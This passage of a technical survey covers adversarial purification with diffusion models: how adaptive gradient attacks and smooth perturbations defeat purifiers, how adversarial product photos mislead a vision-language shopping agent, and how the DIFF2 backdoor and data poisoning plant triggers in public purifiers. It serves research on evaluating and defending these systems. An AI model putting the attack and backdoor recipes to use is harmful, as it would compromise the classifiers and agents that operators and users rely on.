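A diffusion model can also protect a classifier that has not yet been trained. In attacks like BadNets, some training pictures carry the attacker's pattern and a false label, such as "airplane". *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses purification to find and repair these pictures.

The defender first trains a classifier on the suspicious data, and the classifier learns the backdoor. The method then noises each picture to timestep 150 and denoises it, five times in a row, and saves the last ten pictures from each round. The compromised classifier labels all 50. It labels an ordinary picture of a bird as a bird every time. If the picture contains the attacker's pattern, the classifier labels it an airplane at first and a bird once the pattern is gone, and the defender uses this change of label to identify the poisoned picture.

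Repetition is necessary because triggers can change pixels by a large amount. A white square can differ from the pixels it covers by up to 2 on the scale from −1 to 1, more than 30 times the 8/255 limit, while the noise at timestep 150 is only about 0.46.

Purification also damages some clean pictures and changes their labels. To tell these from poisoned pictures, the method looks at the original labels of all the pictures that changed. Poisoned pictures all start with the attacker's label and change to many different ones, so the attacker's label stands out. The method then replaces the suspicious pictures under that label with purified versions and corrects their labels, with the help of a new classifier trained on the data already cleaned.

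Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks they tested, their method found 97.9% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. The trigger worked on the resulting classifiers 1.5% of the time, and they were 93.4% accurate on normal pictures. Four other methods for cleaning datasets left average attack success rates between 12% and 86%. A diffusion model trained only on celebrity faces still worked on CIFAR-10, though accuracy was a few points lower.

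The method failed when the diffusion model had been trained on data containing the same trigger. Zhou and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned with the BadNets pattern, then used it to clean a dataset poisoned with the same pattern. The attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The diffusion model had learned the pattern as a normal part of pictures, so denoising restored it. The same model successfully cleaned datasets poisoned by four other attacks and did not introduce the BadNets pattern into them.

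Zhou and colleagues suggest that a defender without a trustworthy diffusion model should train one on data from several untrusted sources. This works unless the same trigger is in both the diffusion model's training data and the dataset to be cleaned. It does not protect a defender who downloads a diffusion model that someone has deliberately tampered with. Li, Pang and colleagues study that case in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*.

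## How purification holds up against attackers who know about it

DiffPure was first reported to have 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and other researchers took about three years to find out how far stronger attacks could lower that figure. A purifier is much harder to attack than a classifier alone, and researchers disagreed about what counts as a successful attack.

### Why a purifier is hard to attack

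To fool a classifier, an attacker repeatedly follows the gradient, the effect of each pixel value on the classifier's loss. With a purifier in front, the calculation has to go back through every denoising step. Let $\hat x_t$ be the picture under repair at timestep $t$, and let the matrix $J_t$ hold the effect of each value in $\hat x_t$ on each value in $\hat x_{t-1}$. The gradient for the submitted picture $x$ is then

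$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;J_{t^*}^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top}J_1^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}L,$$

and with the DDPM sampler each factor is

$$J_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(I - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)}{\partial \hat x_t}\right).$$

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles to computing the gradient through purification. The gradient passes through thousands of network layers and can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Computing each $J_t$ requires the denoiser's internal activations, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. Each purification also draws new noise, so a gradient that is right for one run can be wrong for the next.

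Attackers usually handle the randomness of purification with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many purifications of the same picture. This takes a lot of computation. An attack with 200 updates, each using 20 purifications of 100 steps, runs the denoiser 400,000 times for one picture, not counting the backward calculations.

Attackers therefore looked for shortcuts, such as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the purifier normally, then treats every $J_t$ as the identity matrix, as if purification returned the picture unchanged. This approximation is fair for a light blur but poor for a diffusion purifier, which changed CIFAR-10 pictures a lot when Liu and Wei measured it. BPDA also drops the denoiser's derivative from the formula, so the attack has no information about how to mislead the denoiser.

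Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is only approximate, and the method does not apply to samplers with discrete steps, such as DDPM.

### Cheaper gradients

DiffAttack uses checkpointing to keep the activations of only one step in memory at a time. It first runs the whole purification and saves just the intermediate images. Then it works backward, rerunning the denoiser on each saved image, calculating the gradient for that step and discarding the activations. For 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the saved images amount to about 300,000 numbers. This method saves memory but requires running the denoiser twice per step.

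Kang and colleagues also changed what the attack tries to achieve. The classifier's loss enters only at the very end of the chain. An ordinary classifier cannot read the noisy pictures in between, and training one for every noise level would cost too much. DiffAttack instead compares the picture at each timestep on the way into the noise, $x_t$, with the picture at the same timestep on the way out, $x'_t$, and tries to increase

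$$L_{dev} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t)\;d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance and $a(t)$ a weight. They proved an upper limit on how far the two can drift apart, which rises with the denoiser's error, so pushing them apart tends to push the denoiser into mistakes. DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by over 20 percentage points more than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, and by over 10 on ImageNet.

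In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim proposed a simpler shortcut, the surrogate process. The attacker computes gradients through a reverse process with fewer, longer steps, then tests the altered image on the real purifier. Backpropagating through this shorter chain fits in memory and includes the denoiser's derivative, which BPDA leaves out.

Lee and Kim also found that projected gradient descent (PGD) with EOT beats AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack on a fixed classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which describes another purifier, likewise warns that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these random defenses.

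By 2024 it was feasible to compute exact gradients. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using PGD with checkpointing, many updates and many noise draws, and measured 45.8% robust accuracy with 100 DDPM steps and 41.2% with DDIM. Using fewer steps made the DDPM version much less robust but hardly affected the DDIM version.

### Steering the denoiser

The case for purification assumes that the denoiser turns any noisy picture into a natural one. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (2025) that an attacker with exact gradients can break that assumption. Every picture the denoiser receives depends on $x$, and every $J_t$ contains the denoiser's derivative, so following the gradient alters $x$ so that the denoiser's predictions shift at each step, until the purified picture belongs to the wrong class. Their theorem states that the attack works as if it were tuning the denoiser's weights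 to cause errors.

The weights never change, unlike in DIFF2, where the attacker tampers with the purifier itself. The theorem is little more than the chain rule. It doesn't establish how far an attacker can change the predictions with a perturbation of only 8/255, so that has to be measured experimentally. It does lead to the testable prediction that a plain attack with exact gradients should need no extra tricks such as DiffAttack's added loss.

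To test this, Kassis and colleagues wrote a program called DiffGrad that corrects several mistakes in earlier calculations:

- Public attack code purified copies of a picture one after another, so researchers averaged over too few. DiffGrad purifies them in parallel, up to 128 at a time on CIFAR-10.
- A widely used software library rounds timesteps, so the backward calculation could call the denoiser at slightly different timesteps from the forward run.
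- Some guided purifiers use their random noise in later calculations, so the backward run has to replay exactly the same noise.
- Guidance is often itself a gradient. Differentiating it takes second derivatives, which the software switches off by default, so earlier attacks missed the guidance in GDMP.

With only ten updates and one purification per picture, the corrected attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that also aimed at exact gradients. GDMP's fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. *ADBM* had already reported a figure at least as low for DiffPure, so the corrections alone did not show plain DiffPure to be weaker than was already known. The much larger drop came from changing how the attack's successes were counted.

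### One purification, the worst of ten, or a vote

Because purification is random, a classifier can label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most early studies purified the attacker's final picture only once. The 2024 study that introduced the DiffHammer attack purified it ten times and counted the attack as successful if any run led to an error. This test was meant to represent an attacker who keeps trying to log in until the system blocks the account, though a spammer may have no such limit.

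Kassis and colleagues proposed that the defender purify several copies and take the majority answer. The choice of rule matters a great deal. This table assumes that the runs are independent and that all the wrong answers agree with each other:

| Chance that one purification fails | Chance that any of ten fails | Chance that most of ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
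| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

A defense that holds nine times out of ten is therefore nearly useless against someone with ten attempts and nearly perfect with a vote.

Kassis and colleagues then ran three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16, and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The "earlier gradients" column gives results from the DiffHammer study, which used PGD as its standard attack, whereas Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack.

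| Purifier | Attack | Worst of ten, earlier gradients | Worst of ten, corrected gradients | Majority of ten, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
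| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

GDMP did worse than DiffPure, probably because its guidance pulls the image back toward the attacked one. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the standard attack reduced accuracy to between 12% and 21% when judged by the worst of eight purifications, and to between 30% and 33% by majority vote.

Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from 256 test pictures, so 17.19% is 44 pictures and the margin of error is about five points either way. This sample is large enough to show that single-purification scores were far too high, but hardly large enough to rank the three attacks. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the worst-of-ten column to chance, but on DiffPure 26 pictures withstood DiffHammer and 44 withstood the standard attack, a rather large gap for chance. In the majority vote, however, the specialized attacks beat the standard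 attack by at most six pictures, and DiffHammer was clearly weaker on GDMP. The prediction that extra tricks are unnecessary mostly holds.

The worst-of-ten test is also harsher than its name suggests. The attack checks ten purifications after each of up to 100 updates and stops at the first error, so an image may be purified up to 1,000 times. An image that is misclassified only once in 300 runs would probably count as broken, although a real attacker might have to submit it hundreds of times. This problem affects the majority vote much less, and DiffPure still scores below 40% under that test.

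### Smooth changes that survive the noise

The majority vote kept some robustness because ordinary perturbations change neighboring pixels in unrelated ways, which random noise hides well. Smooth changes are harder to hide. At timestep 75, the noise on a single pixel is about four times as large as an 8/255 perturbation. Averaging over an 8 by 8 block of pixels cuts the noise to an eighth of its size but leaves a uniform shift unchanged, so a shift of 8/255 is then about twice as large as the noise. The denoiser is also unlikely to remove such a shift, since gradual changes in brightness are common in natural pictures.

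Kassis and colleagues built an attack on this idea by adapting UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks. It adds a change $\delta$ to the picture and passes the result through a chain of filters $F$, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Every pixel has its own weights, so the attack can smooth heavily where people are unlikely to notice. With $P$ for the purifier and $M_y$ for the classifier's probability of the correct label, the attack minimizes

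$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_y(P(x_{adv}))\big] + c\,\max\{\text{LPIPS}(x,x_{adv}) - 0.05,\;0\}, \qquad x_{adv} = F(x+\delta).$$

LPIPS is the same kind of perceptual distance that limits Nightshade's changes, and it replaces the limit on individual pixel values.

Majority voting hardly helped against this attack. On CIFAR-10, with 128 purified copies in each vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with a larger one, while GDMP's was at most 0.39%. No combination exceeded 0.39% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, because the classifier had been trained on a different kind of perturbation.

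These numbers are not directly comparable with the 8/255 results, since the attacker may change some pixels by much more. The claim that people won't notice the changes is based on a threshold from earlier work and some sample pictures, without a new test on viewers. Still, for most uses, limiting how visible the changes are is more realistic than limiting how much each pixel can change.

### Newer defenses and how their designers tested them

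MimicDiffusion (2024) starts from pure noise and uses the submitted picture only to guide the denoising. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10. All of the attacker's influence passes through the guidance, which ordinary software leaves out of the gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance, accuracy in the worst of 128 purifications fell to 2.73% and 4.3% for the two classifiers. With a majority vote, accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73%, below DiffPure's.

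CLIPure, a 2025 defense, had the same flaw. It repairs a picture $z$ through repeated small steps that reduce a guidance loss $L_g$:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla L_g(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L_g(z_k).$$

If the attack software treats the guidance gradient as a constant, it drops the term that accounts for purification. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) restored this term in *TARO*, and the robust accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to zero.

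Their own defense, TARO, also repairs the picture in repeated steps. At each step, it adds light noise to one copy of the picture and heavy noise to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy, $u_f$, keeps the detail but may also keep the perturbation, while the heavily noised copy, $u_c$, loses both. TARO then moves the picture toward $u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$, with $\gamma$ around 1.5.

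On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the version with two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but that attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification process, it kept 71.09% accuracy on 128 images. Even this figure may be too high, because Score-Opt, an older defense of the same type, scored 64.96% in the PGD test and 74.22% in the AutoAttack test, which was supposed to be stricter. This suggests that AutoAttack was again the weaker attack.

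TARO did better with an added model of what perturbations look like, which has to be trained on examples of attacks. This version scored 87.50% in the AutoAttack test and 90.10% against DiffBreak's smooth changes, where a DiffPure-style purifier scored 0%. The 90.10% result comes from only 64 images. Wesego and Rooshenas handled gradients more carefully than most, but they were testing their own defense. MimicDiffusion and CLIPure also scored around 90% until other people attacked them.

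*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) used far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 it worked best with noise of size 16, while DiffPure's timestep 100 corresponds to about 0.34. This much noise destroys almost all of the picture, so NADD pulls each denoising step toward a target close to the submitted picture, shifted by a random amount. The pull weakens as the noise fades and stops before the end. Without that early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero because the denoiser rebuilt the perturbation. The random shift probably matters less than the early stop, since it works best at a length of up to 1 and an 8/255 perturbation can be longer.

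The purifier NADD kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, a record according to Nguyen and colleagues, and it takes about one second per image. The best earlier purifier, by Lee and Kim, kept 42.15% and took 47 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues tested 512 images, so the two-point lead is within the margin of error, and they copied the competing methods' scores from other papers.

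AutoAttack overstates the robustness of purifiers, as the CIFAR-10 results show. Under AutoAttack, NADD kept 71.1% accuracy and the best comparable adversarially trained classifier kept 63.4%. Under PGD with EOT, NADD kept 59.5% and that classifier kept 66.0%. The lower score is the better estimate for each defense, which puts adversarial training ahead, 63.4% to 59.5%. The ImageNet results come from AutoAttack alone, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD to future work.

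### One defense, five scores

DiffPure's published scores seem contradictory because they were measured against different attacks. The figures below are all for WideResNet-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The first three come from the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, and the others from Kassis and colleagues.

| Attack | What counts as the classifier's answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | One purification | 81.5% |
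| AutoAttack | One purification | 63.1% |
| PGD with EOT | One purification | 46.8% |
| Corrected gradients | Wrong if any of 20 purifications fails | 30.9% |
| Smooth changes with a perceptual limit | Majority of 128 purifications | 2.7% |

The first three rows differ in how well the attacker calculates or uses the gradient, so their higher scores reflect weak attacks and are little evidence of DiffPure's robustness. The fourth row also allows the attacker more attempts, which is the right assumption for a spam filter but too strict for a service that blocks people after one failure. The last row uses a different definition of a small perturbation. A company choosing a purifier needs the row that matches its situation, which is one of the last two if the attacker has downloaded the model.

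### Attackers who cannot see the purifier

Many attackers do not know about the purifier, and against them purification can remove nearly all of the attack's effect. Zhao and colleagues used AutoAttack to create adversarial images against an ImageNet classifier without accounting for the purifier, then cleaned the images with EditorClean, their tool for removing protective perturbations. The classifier got 65.6% of them right, compared with 69.0% of clean images also put through EditorClean.

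Kassis and colleagues suggest giving the purifier private random dynamics as one direction for research, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that secrecy alone helps surprisingly little. They used one public purifier, a diffusion model with three DDIM steps, to compute perturbations of at most 4/255 for 500 ImageNet-type pictures. They then tested the perturbations on eight other defenses without access to any of those defenses.

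| Defense | Success of an attack on the classifier alone | Success of an attack through the public purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (noise level chosen for each picture) | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |

The attack's success rate averaged 80.4%, including against the classifier with no defense, and it took 2.3 minutes per picture. The choice of public purifier mattered, since perturbations computed through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that different purifiers leave similar parts of a picture sensitive to change.

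The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage, since every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier and the attacker had a copy of it. A company that kept both its classifier and its purifier private would probably be safer, but the experiment did not test that case. Many real systems do use public models, though.

### Purifying the screens that AI agents read

AI agents that shop or browse for people often work from screenshots of web pages, and strangers supply many of the images on those pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPure, a protocol for testing purifiers in this setting. The main agent, which used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to get the agent to choose it.

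The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64 levels. Such changes are visible, but human annotators still recognized the products. The attacker also prepared the photos so that the attack would still work after compression and rescaling. Without a defense, one version of the attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages.

Against attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defense, a fast version of the purifier Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy, while JPEG compression, added noise and reduced color depth kept at most 40.0%. Each defense lowered accuracy on clean pages by about three points. When the attacker optimized through the defense, the purifier's accuracy on the full set of prepared attacks fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and JPEG's fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of the purifier with more noise kept 80.8%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are upper limits.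 Their attack averaged over only two noise draws per update, while the tests of classifiers used ten or more.

The noise level mattered more than sophisticated ways of choosing it. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each picture needs, kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimator can't distinguish a smooth perturbation from normal content, so SSNI adds too little noise.

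The usual limit of 256 by 256 pixels is a bigger problem for screens than for small photographs, because shrinking a page makes small print unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture lowered accuracy by 35.7 points even with no attack. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points when the picture was instead cut into overlapping tiles, as GrIDPure does, with each tile purified at full resolution and the answer decided by a vote over 20 purifications.

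## Backdoored diffusion models used as purifiers

DIFF2, which Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, changes the diffusion model itself, whereas the attacks on purification described so far change only the picture. The attacker publishes a diffusion model that cleans pictures about as well as any other, except that it leaves a particular faint pattern intact. This pattern makes the classifier that receives the purified picture give a wrong answer.

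The victim downloads the backdoored model, checks that it performs as advertised and puts it in front of their own classifier. The attacker has no access to that classifier and may not know its design. People often rely on strangers' models because training a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. The 2024 preprint of *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* cites a DDPM for pictures of bedrooms that took eight graphics cards more than two weeks to train.

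The researchers cite the malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2024 as a sign that the threat is realistic. Those files contained harmful code, so they are not evidence that anyone has uploaded a tampered purifier.

### Making a pattern that the purifier keeps

The attacker makes a triggered picture $x_r$ by blending a clean picture $x$ with a fixed pattern $r$ of the same size:

$$x_r = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,r.$$

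The default weight $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the pattern's values stay within the normal pixel range, no pixel can change by more than 5% of that range, or 12.75 brightness levels. A typical pixel then changes by about half as much. The trigger is faint, though it can exceed the 8/255 limit that most purification studies set for attackers.

Ideally, the attacker would choose the pattern and retrain the denoiser together, so that each triggered picture fools the classifier after purification. That would mean calculating gradients through the whole random denoising process, the same difficulty that held back attacks on clean purifiers. Li and colleagues replace this goal with two easier ones. The triggered picture should fool a classifier before purification, and the purifier should return it unchanged. The combined loss is

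$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\;\; L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda_1 L_{\text{triggered}}(r,\theta) \;+\; \lambda_2 L_{\text{fool}}(r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss averaged over normal pictures, which keeps the model good at cleaning them. The second is the same loss averaged over triggered pictures, which teaches the model to reproduce them. The third is a classification loss that makes the trigger pattern harmful. It is low when a surrogate classifier, a stand-in that the attacker owns, gives triggered pictures the attacker's label.

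Even this version is hard to solve in one step, so the attack has two stages. It first optimizes the pattern against the surrogate, without a diffusion model. It then holds the pattern fixed and fine-tunes a clean denoiser on normal and triggered images for 20 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training set.

Two adjustments help the fine-tuning. The normal and triggered copies of a picture get the same random noise, so the trigger pattern is the only difference between them. The triggered copies are used only at timesteps up to 300, because purifiers never add more than moderate noise.

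For example, if a pixel has value 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1 and the trigger pattern is black there, the trigger lowers the value to 0.52. At timestep 75, with a random noise draw of 0.5, the noisy value is about 0.627. A clean denoiser that can infer the original picture from the surrounding pixels treats the missing 0.08 as noise and predicts about 0.19, so the sampler restores the pixel to 0.6. DIFF2 trains the denoiser to predict 0.5 instead, which leaves the pixel at 0.52.

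That answer of 0.5 is the noise that went in. In BadDiffusion, the correct answer for an altered example also includes a fraction of the trigger, and that fraction is right for only one sampler. DIFF2 leaves the trigger out of the answer, which probably explains why it works about equally well with different samplers. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 81.7% of the time with DDPM, 82.7% with DDIM, and 82.3% and 83.1% with two continuous-time versions of the process.

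In effect, the method trains the model to treat the pattern as a normal part of pictures. Zhou and colleagues had already found this by accident in 2023, when a diffusion model trained on poisoned pictures restored the BadNets pattern while cleaning a dataset.

### Why the same picture goes in and comes out

Li and colleagues call their design symmetric because the purifier returns both normal and triggered images unchanged. The more obvious design is asymmetric. It trains the purifier to add a harmful perturbation whenever a trigger is present, and the trigger can be any pattern, such as a small square.

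An attack using a 5 by 5 patch in the corner and a perturbation of about 8/255 still worked, causing wrong answers on 87.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. But accuracy on normal images fell from 89.2% to 80.6% with DDPM and from 91.8% to 70.5% with one of the continuous-time samplers, and training often collapsed. Triggers that blended in a Hello Kitty image or slightly warped the input had success rates of only 47.2% and 64.3%, also with accuracy around 81%. This is probably because the denoiser has to reproduce most images faithfully and alter a few, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart after noising.

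Using a different pattern for every picture worked even worse, cutting accuracy on normal pictures to 47.6%. Such patterns resemble random noise, so a denoiser that learns to keep them also keeps ordinary noise. Normal pictures still contained a lot of noise after this model purified them.

A theorem in the paper offers a reason to expect that a small amount of retraining is enough for the symmetric design. Let $q_r$ be the distribution of triggered pictures, which the attacker wants the purifier to return, and let $\hat p$ be the distribution that a clean diffusion model returns when it starts from triggered pictures mixed with a share $a$ of noise. Then

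$$D_{KL}(q_r\,\Vert\,\hat p)\;\le\; J_{SM} + D_{KL}(q_T\,\Vert\,\rho) + F(a) - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\hat p\cdot r\big] + o(\lVert r\rVert^2).$$

The first term is the clean model's training loss. The second compares fully noised images ($q_T$) with pure noise ($\rho$) and is close to zero. $F(a)$ shrinks to zero as the share of noise approaches 1. The remaining terms depend on the trigger. If all the terms on the right are small, the clean model's output is already close to what the attacker wants.

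The theorem makes the attack plausible but proves little. It bounds the distance between two sets of images, not how many weights must change or how many training steps are needed. $F(a)$ vanishes only when the input is almost all noise, while a purifier adds a modest amount. For a well-trained model, the term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\hat p\cdot r]$ is also close to zero for any trigger, because the gradient of a distribution's log-density averages to zero over its own samples. The trigger's real effect is therefore in the remaining term, which the theorem does not calculate. The experiments are much better evidence that the retraining is easy.

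### Why the trigger has to be in the picture

TrojDiff and BadDiffusion put their triggers in the starting noise. A purifier draws its noise on the victim's computer, so the attacker controls only the image. The trigger must therefore be in the image and survive the noise that the purifier adds.

Li and colleagues concluded that BadDiffusion would be difficult to adapt to this setting, because it links the trigger to one specific output. They did adapt TrojDiff, by training on

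$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;r \;+\; \gamma\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon \;+\; \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x.$$

In the first version, called patching, $x$ is a clean picture and the denoiser learns to turn the result into a harmful one. In the second, called adversarial, $x$ is already a harmful picture and the denoiser learns to return it.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 purifier | Accuracy on normal pictures | Attack success rate |
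|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, patching | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| TrojDiff, adversarial | 23.4% | 76.5% |
| DIFF2 | 89.0% | 81.7% |

The attack in the second row is weaker than it looks. At 23.4% accuracy, the system already misclassifies 76.6% of normal images. If the success rate counts any wrong answer, as in DIFF2's default setting, the trigger had no effect, and the purifier was so broken that anyone who tested it would reject it.

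The researchers suspect that TrojDiff's formula activates the backdoor only approximately when the trigger is in the picture. The weights in the formula support this. During training, the trigger's weight falls from 0.247 at timestep 75 to 0.044 at timestep 10 as the picture gets cleaner. In a submitted picture, the trigger has the same weight as the rest of the picture, which rises from 0.969 to 0.999 over the same timesteps, so the denoiser receives a much stronger trigger than the one it learned to respond to. TrojDiff also shrinks the random noise by the factor $\gamma$, whereas an honest operator's purifier adds it at full strength.

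### How well DIFF2 worked

The main tests used DDPM and purified each image from timestep 75. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only if it gives the attacker's chosen label. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the clean purifier and the second for the backdoored one.

| Dataset | Accuracy on normal pictures | Untargeted success on triggered pictures | Targeted success on triggered pictures |
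|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 89.0% | 11.6% / 81.7% | 10.4% / 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% / 60.1% | 41.6% / 94.1% | 0.8% / 77.2% |
| CelebA | 75.4% / 75.3% | 37.2% / 70.5% | 18.7% / 62.1% |

With a clean purifier on CIFAR-10, the trigger had almost no effect, adding less than one percentage point to the classifier's 10.8% error rate on normal images. The targeted figure of 10.4% is about what one would expect when a tenth of the images belong to the target class. The CelebA figure of 37.2% is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 27.2% for what seems to be the same measurement.

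The headline CIFAR-10 results of 81.7% and 78.4% probably come from a stronger version of the attack, which optimizes the pattern against three surrogate classifiers, although the paper lists a single surrogate as its default. They are identical to that version's results. With a single surrogate, the same test gave 78.6% and 67.5%.

The attack's success rate barely depends on how much the operator purifies, staying around 78% as the starting timestep went from 25 to 125. Denoising in a single step, a common shortcut, raised it to 88.9%. The size of the pattern matters much more. A 16 by 16 pixel pattern, which covers a quarter of the picture, succeeded only about 10% of the time, roughly the normal error rate.

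The attack's success also depends on the victim's classifier. The next table shows the success rates when the attacker optimized the pattern against a small ResNet-18 and the victim used a different classifier. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DLA-34 are built mainly from convolutions, like ResNet-18. The Vision Transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Victim's classifier | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
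|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| DLA-34 | 79.3% | 72.1% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| ViT | 35.4% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 41.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack on ViT did no better than chance because the pattern itself is weak against ViT. Without any purifier, the pattern fooled ViT 38.7% of the time and ResNet-50 82.1% of the time, close to the rates with the backdoored purifier in place. DIFF2 can only preserve the harm the pattern already does, so a classifier that resists the pattern is also safe from the backdoor.

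Attackers can raise the success rate on ViT in two ways. One is to add a ViT to the surrogates, which raised it to 57.3% untargeted and 36.5% targeted. The resulting pattern also transferred to Swin, another transformer, with rates of 54.6% and 38.1%. The other is to strengthen the pattern. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, raising $\alpha$ from 0.06 to 0.10 increased success on ViT from 30.4% to 50.7%, but the trigger could then change a pixel by up to 25 brightness levels.

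The ImageNet figures lack a comparison with a clean purifier, so it is unclear how much of the 74.2% is due to the backdoor. Accuracy on normal images was also surprisingly high, at 84% to 90%. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 normally do worse than that on all 1,000 ImageNet classes even without a purifier, so the test may have covered fewer classes.

### What happens to certificates

Li and colleagues also tested DIFF2 on Carlini and colleagues' certification procedure, using 500 images per dataset and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy, first with the clean denoiser, then with the backdoored one.

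| Dataset | Radius | Normal pictures | Triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% / 59.8% | 59.8% / 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3% / 44.2% | 46.7% / 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8% / 25.6% | 27.4% / 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3% / 15.4% | 16.6% / 4.7% |

The certificates are still valid for the backdoored system, but the trigger is too large for them to cover. A pattern that changes a typical pixel by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 has an L2 norm of about 1.4, well beyond either radius. The certificate therefore applies to the triggered image as submitted, for which most of the 10,000 votes are wrong. Majority voting does not protect against this backdoor because the trigger survives in nearly every copy.

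In the table, the backdoored system's certified accuracy on triggered pictures is higher at radius 1.0 than at 0.5 for both datasets. This makes no sense as it stands, because every picture certified at 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. The researchers suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger, but certification calculates the radius from the votes and applies no perturbation of that size. Accuracy can be higher at 1.0 only if the two rows come from different amounts of added noise. More noise would hide the trigger better, which fits the result, but the paper lists only one noise level.

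### Poisoning without touching the model

In a second scenario, the victim fine-tunes a clean diffusion model on images from the internet, and the attacker only adds triggered images to that collection. The attacker needs no control over the training, because DIFF2 uses the ordinary loss for triggered images. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff cannot work this way, because their poisoned examples need a different forward process.

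A clean DDPM was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at different poison rates, and untargeted attack success was measured against a ResNet-50. The middle column is based on the assumption that the full training set of 50,000 images was used.

| Poison rate | Altered pictures | Attack success rate | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 79.1% | 88.9% |

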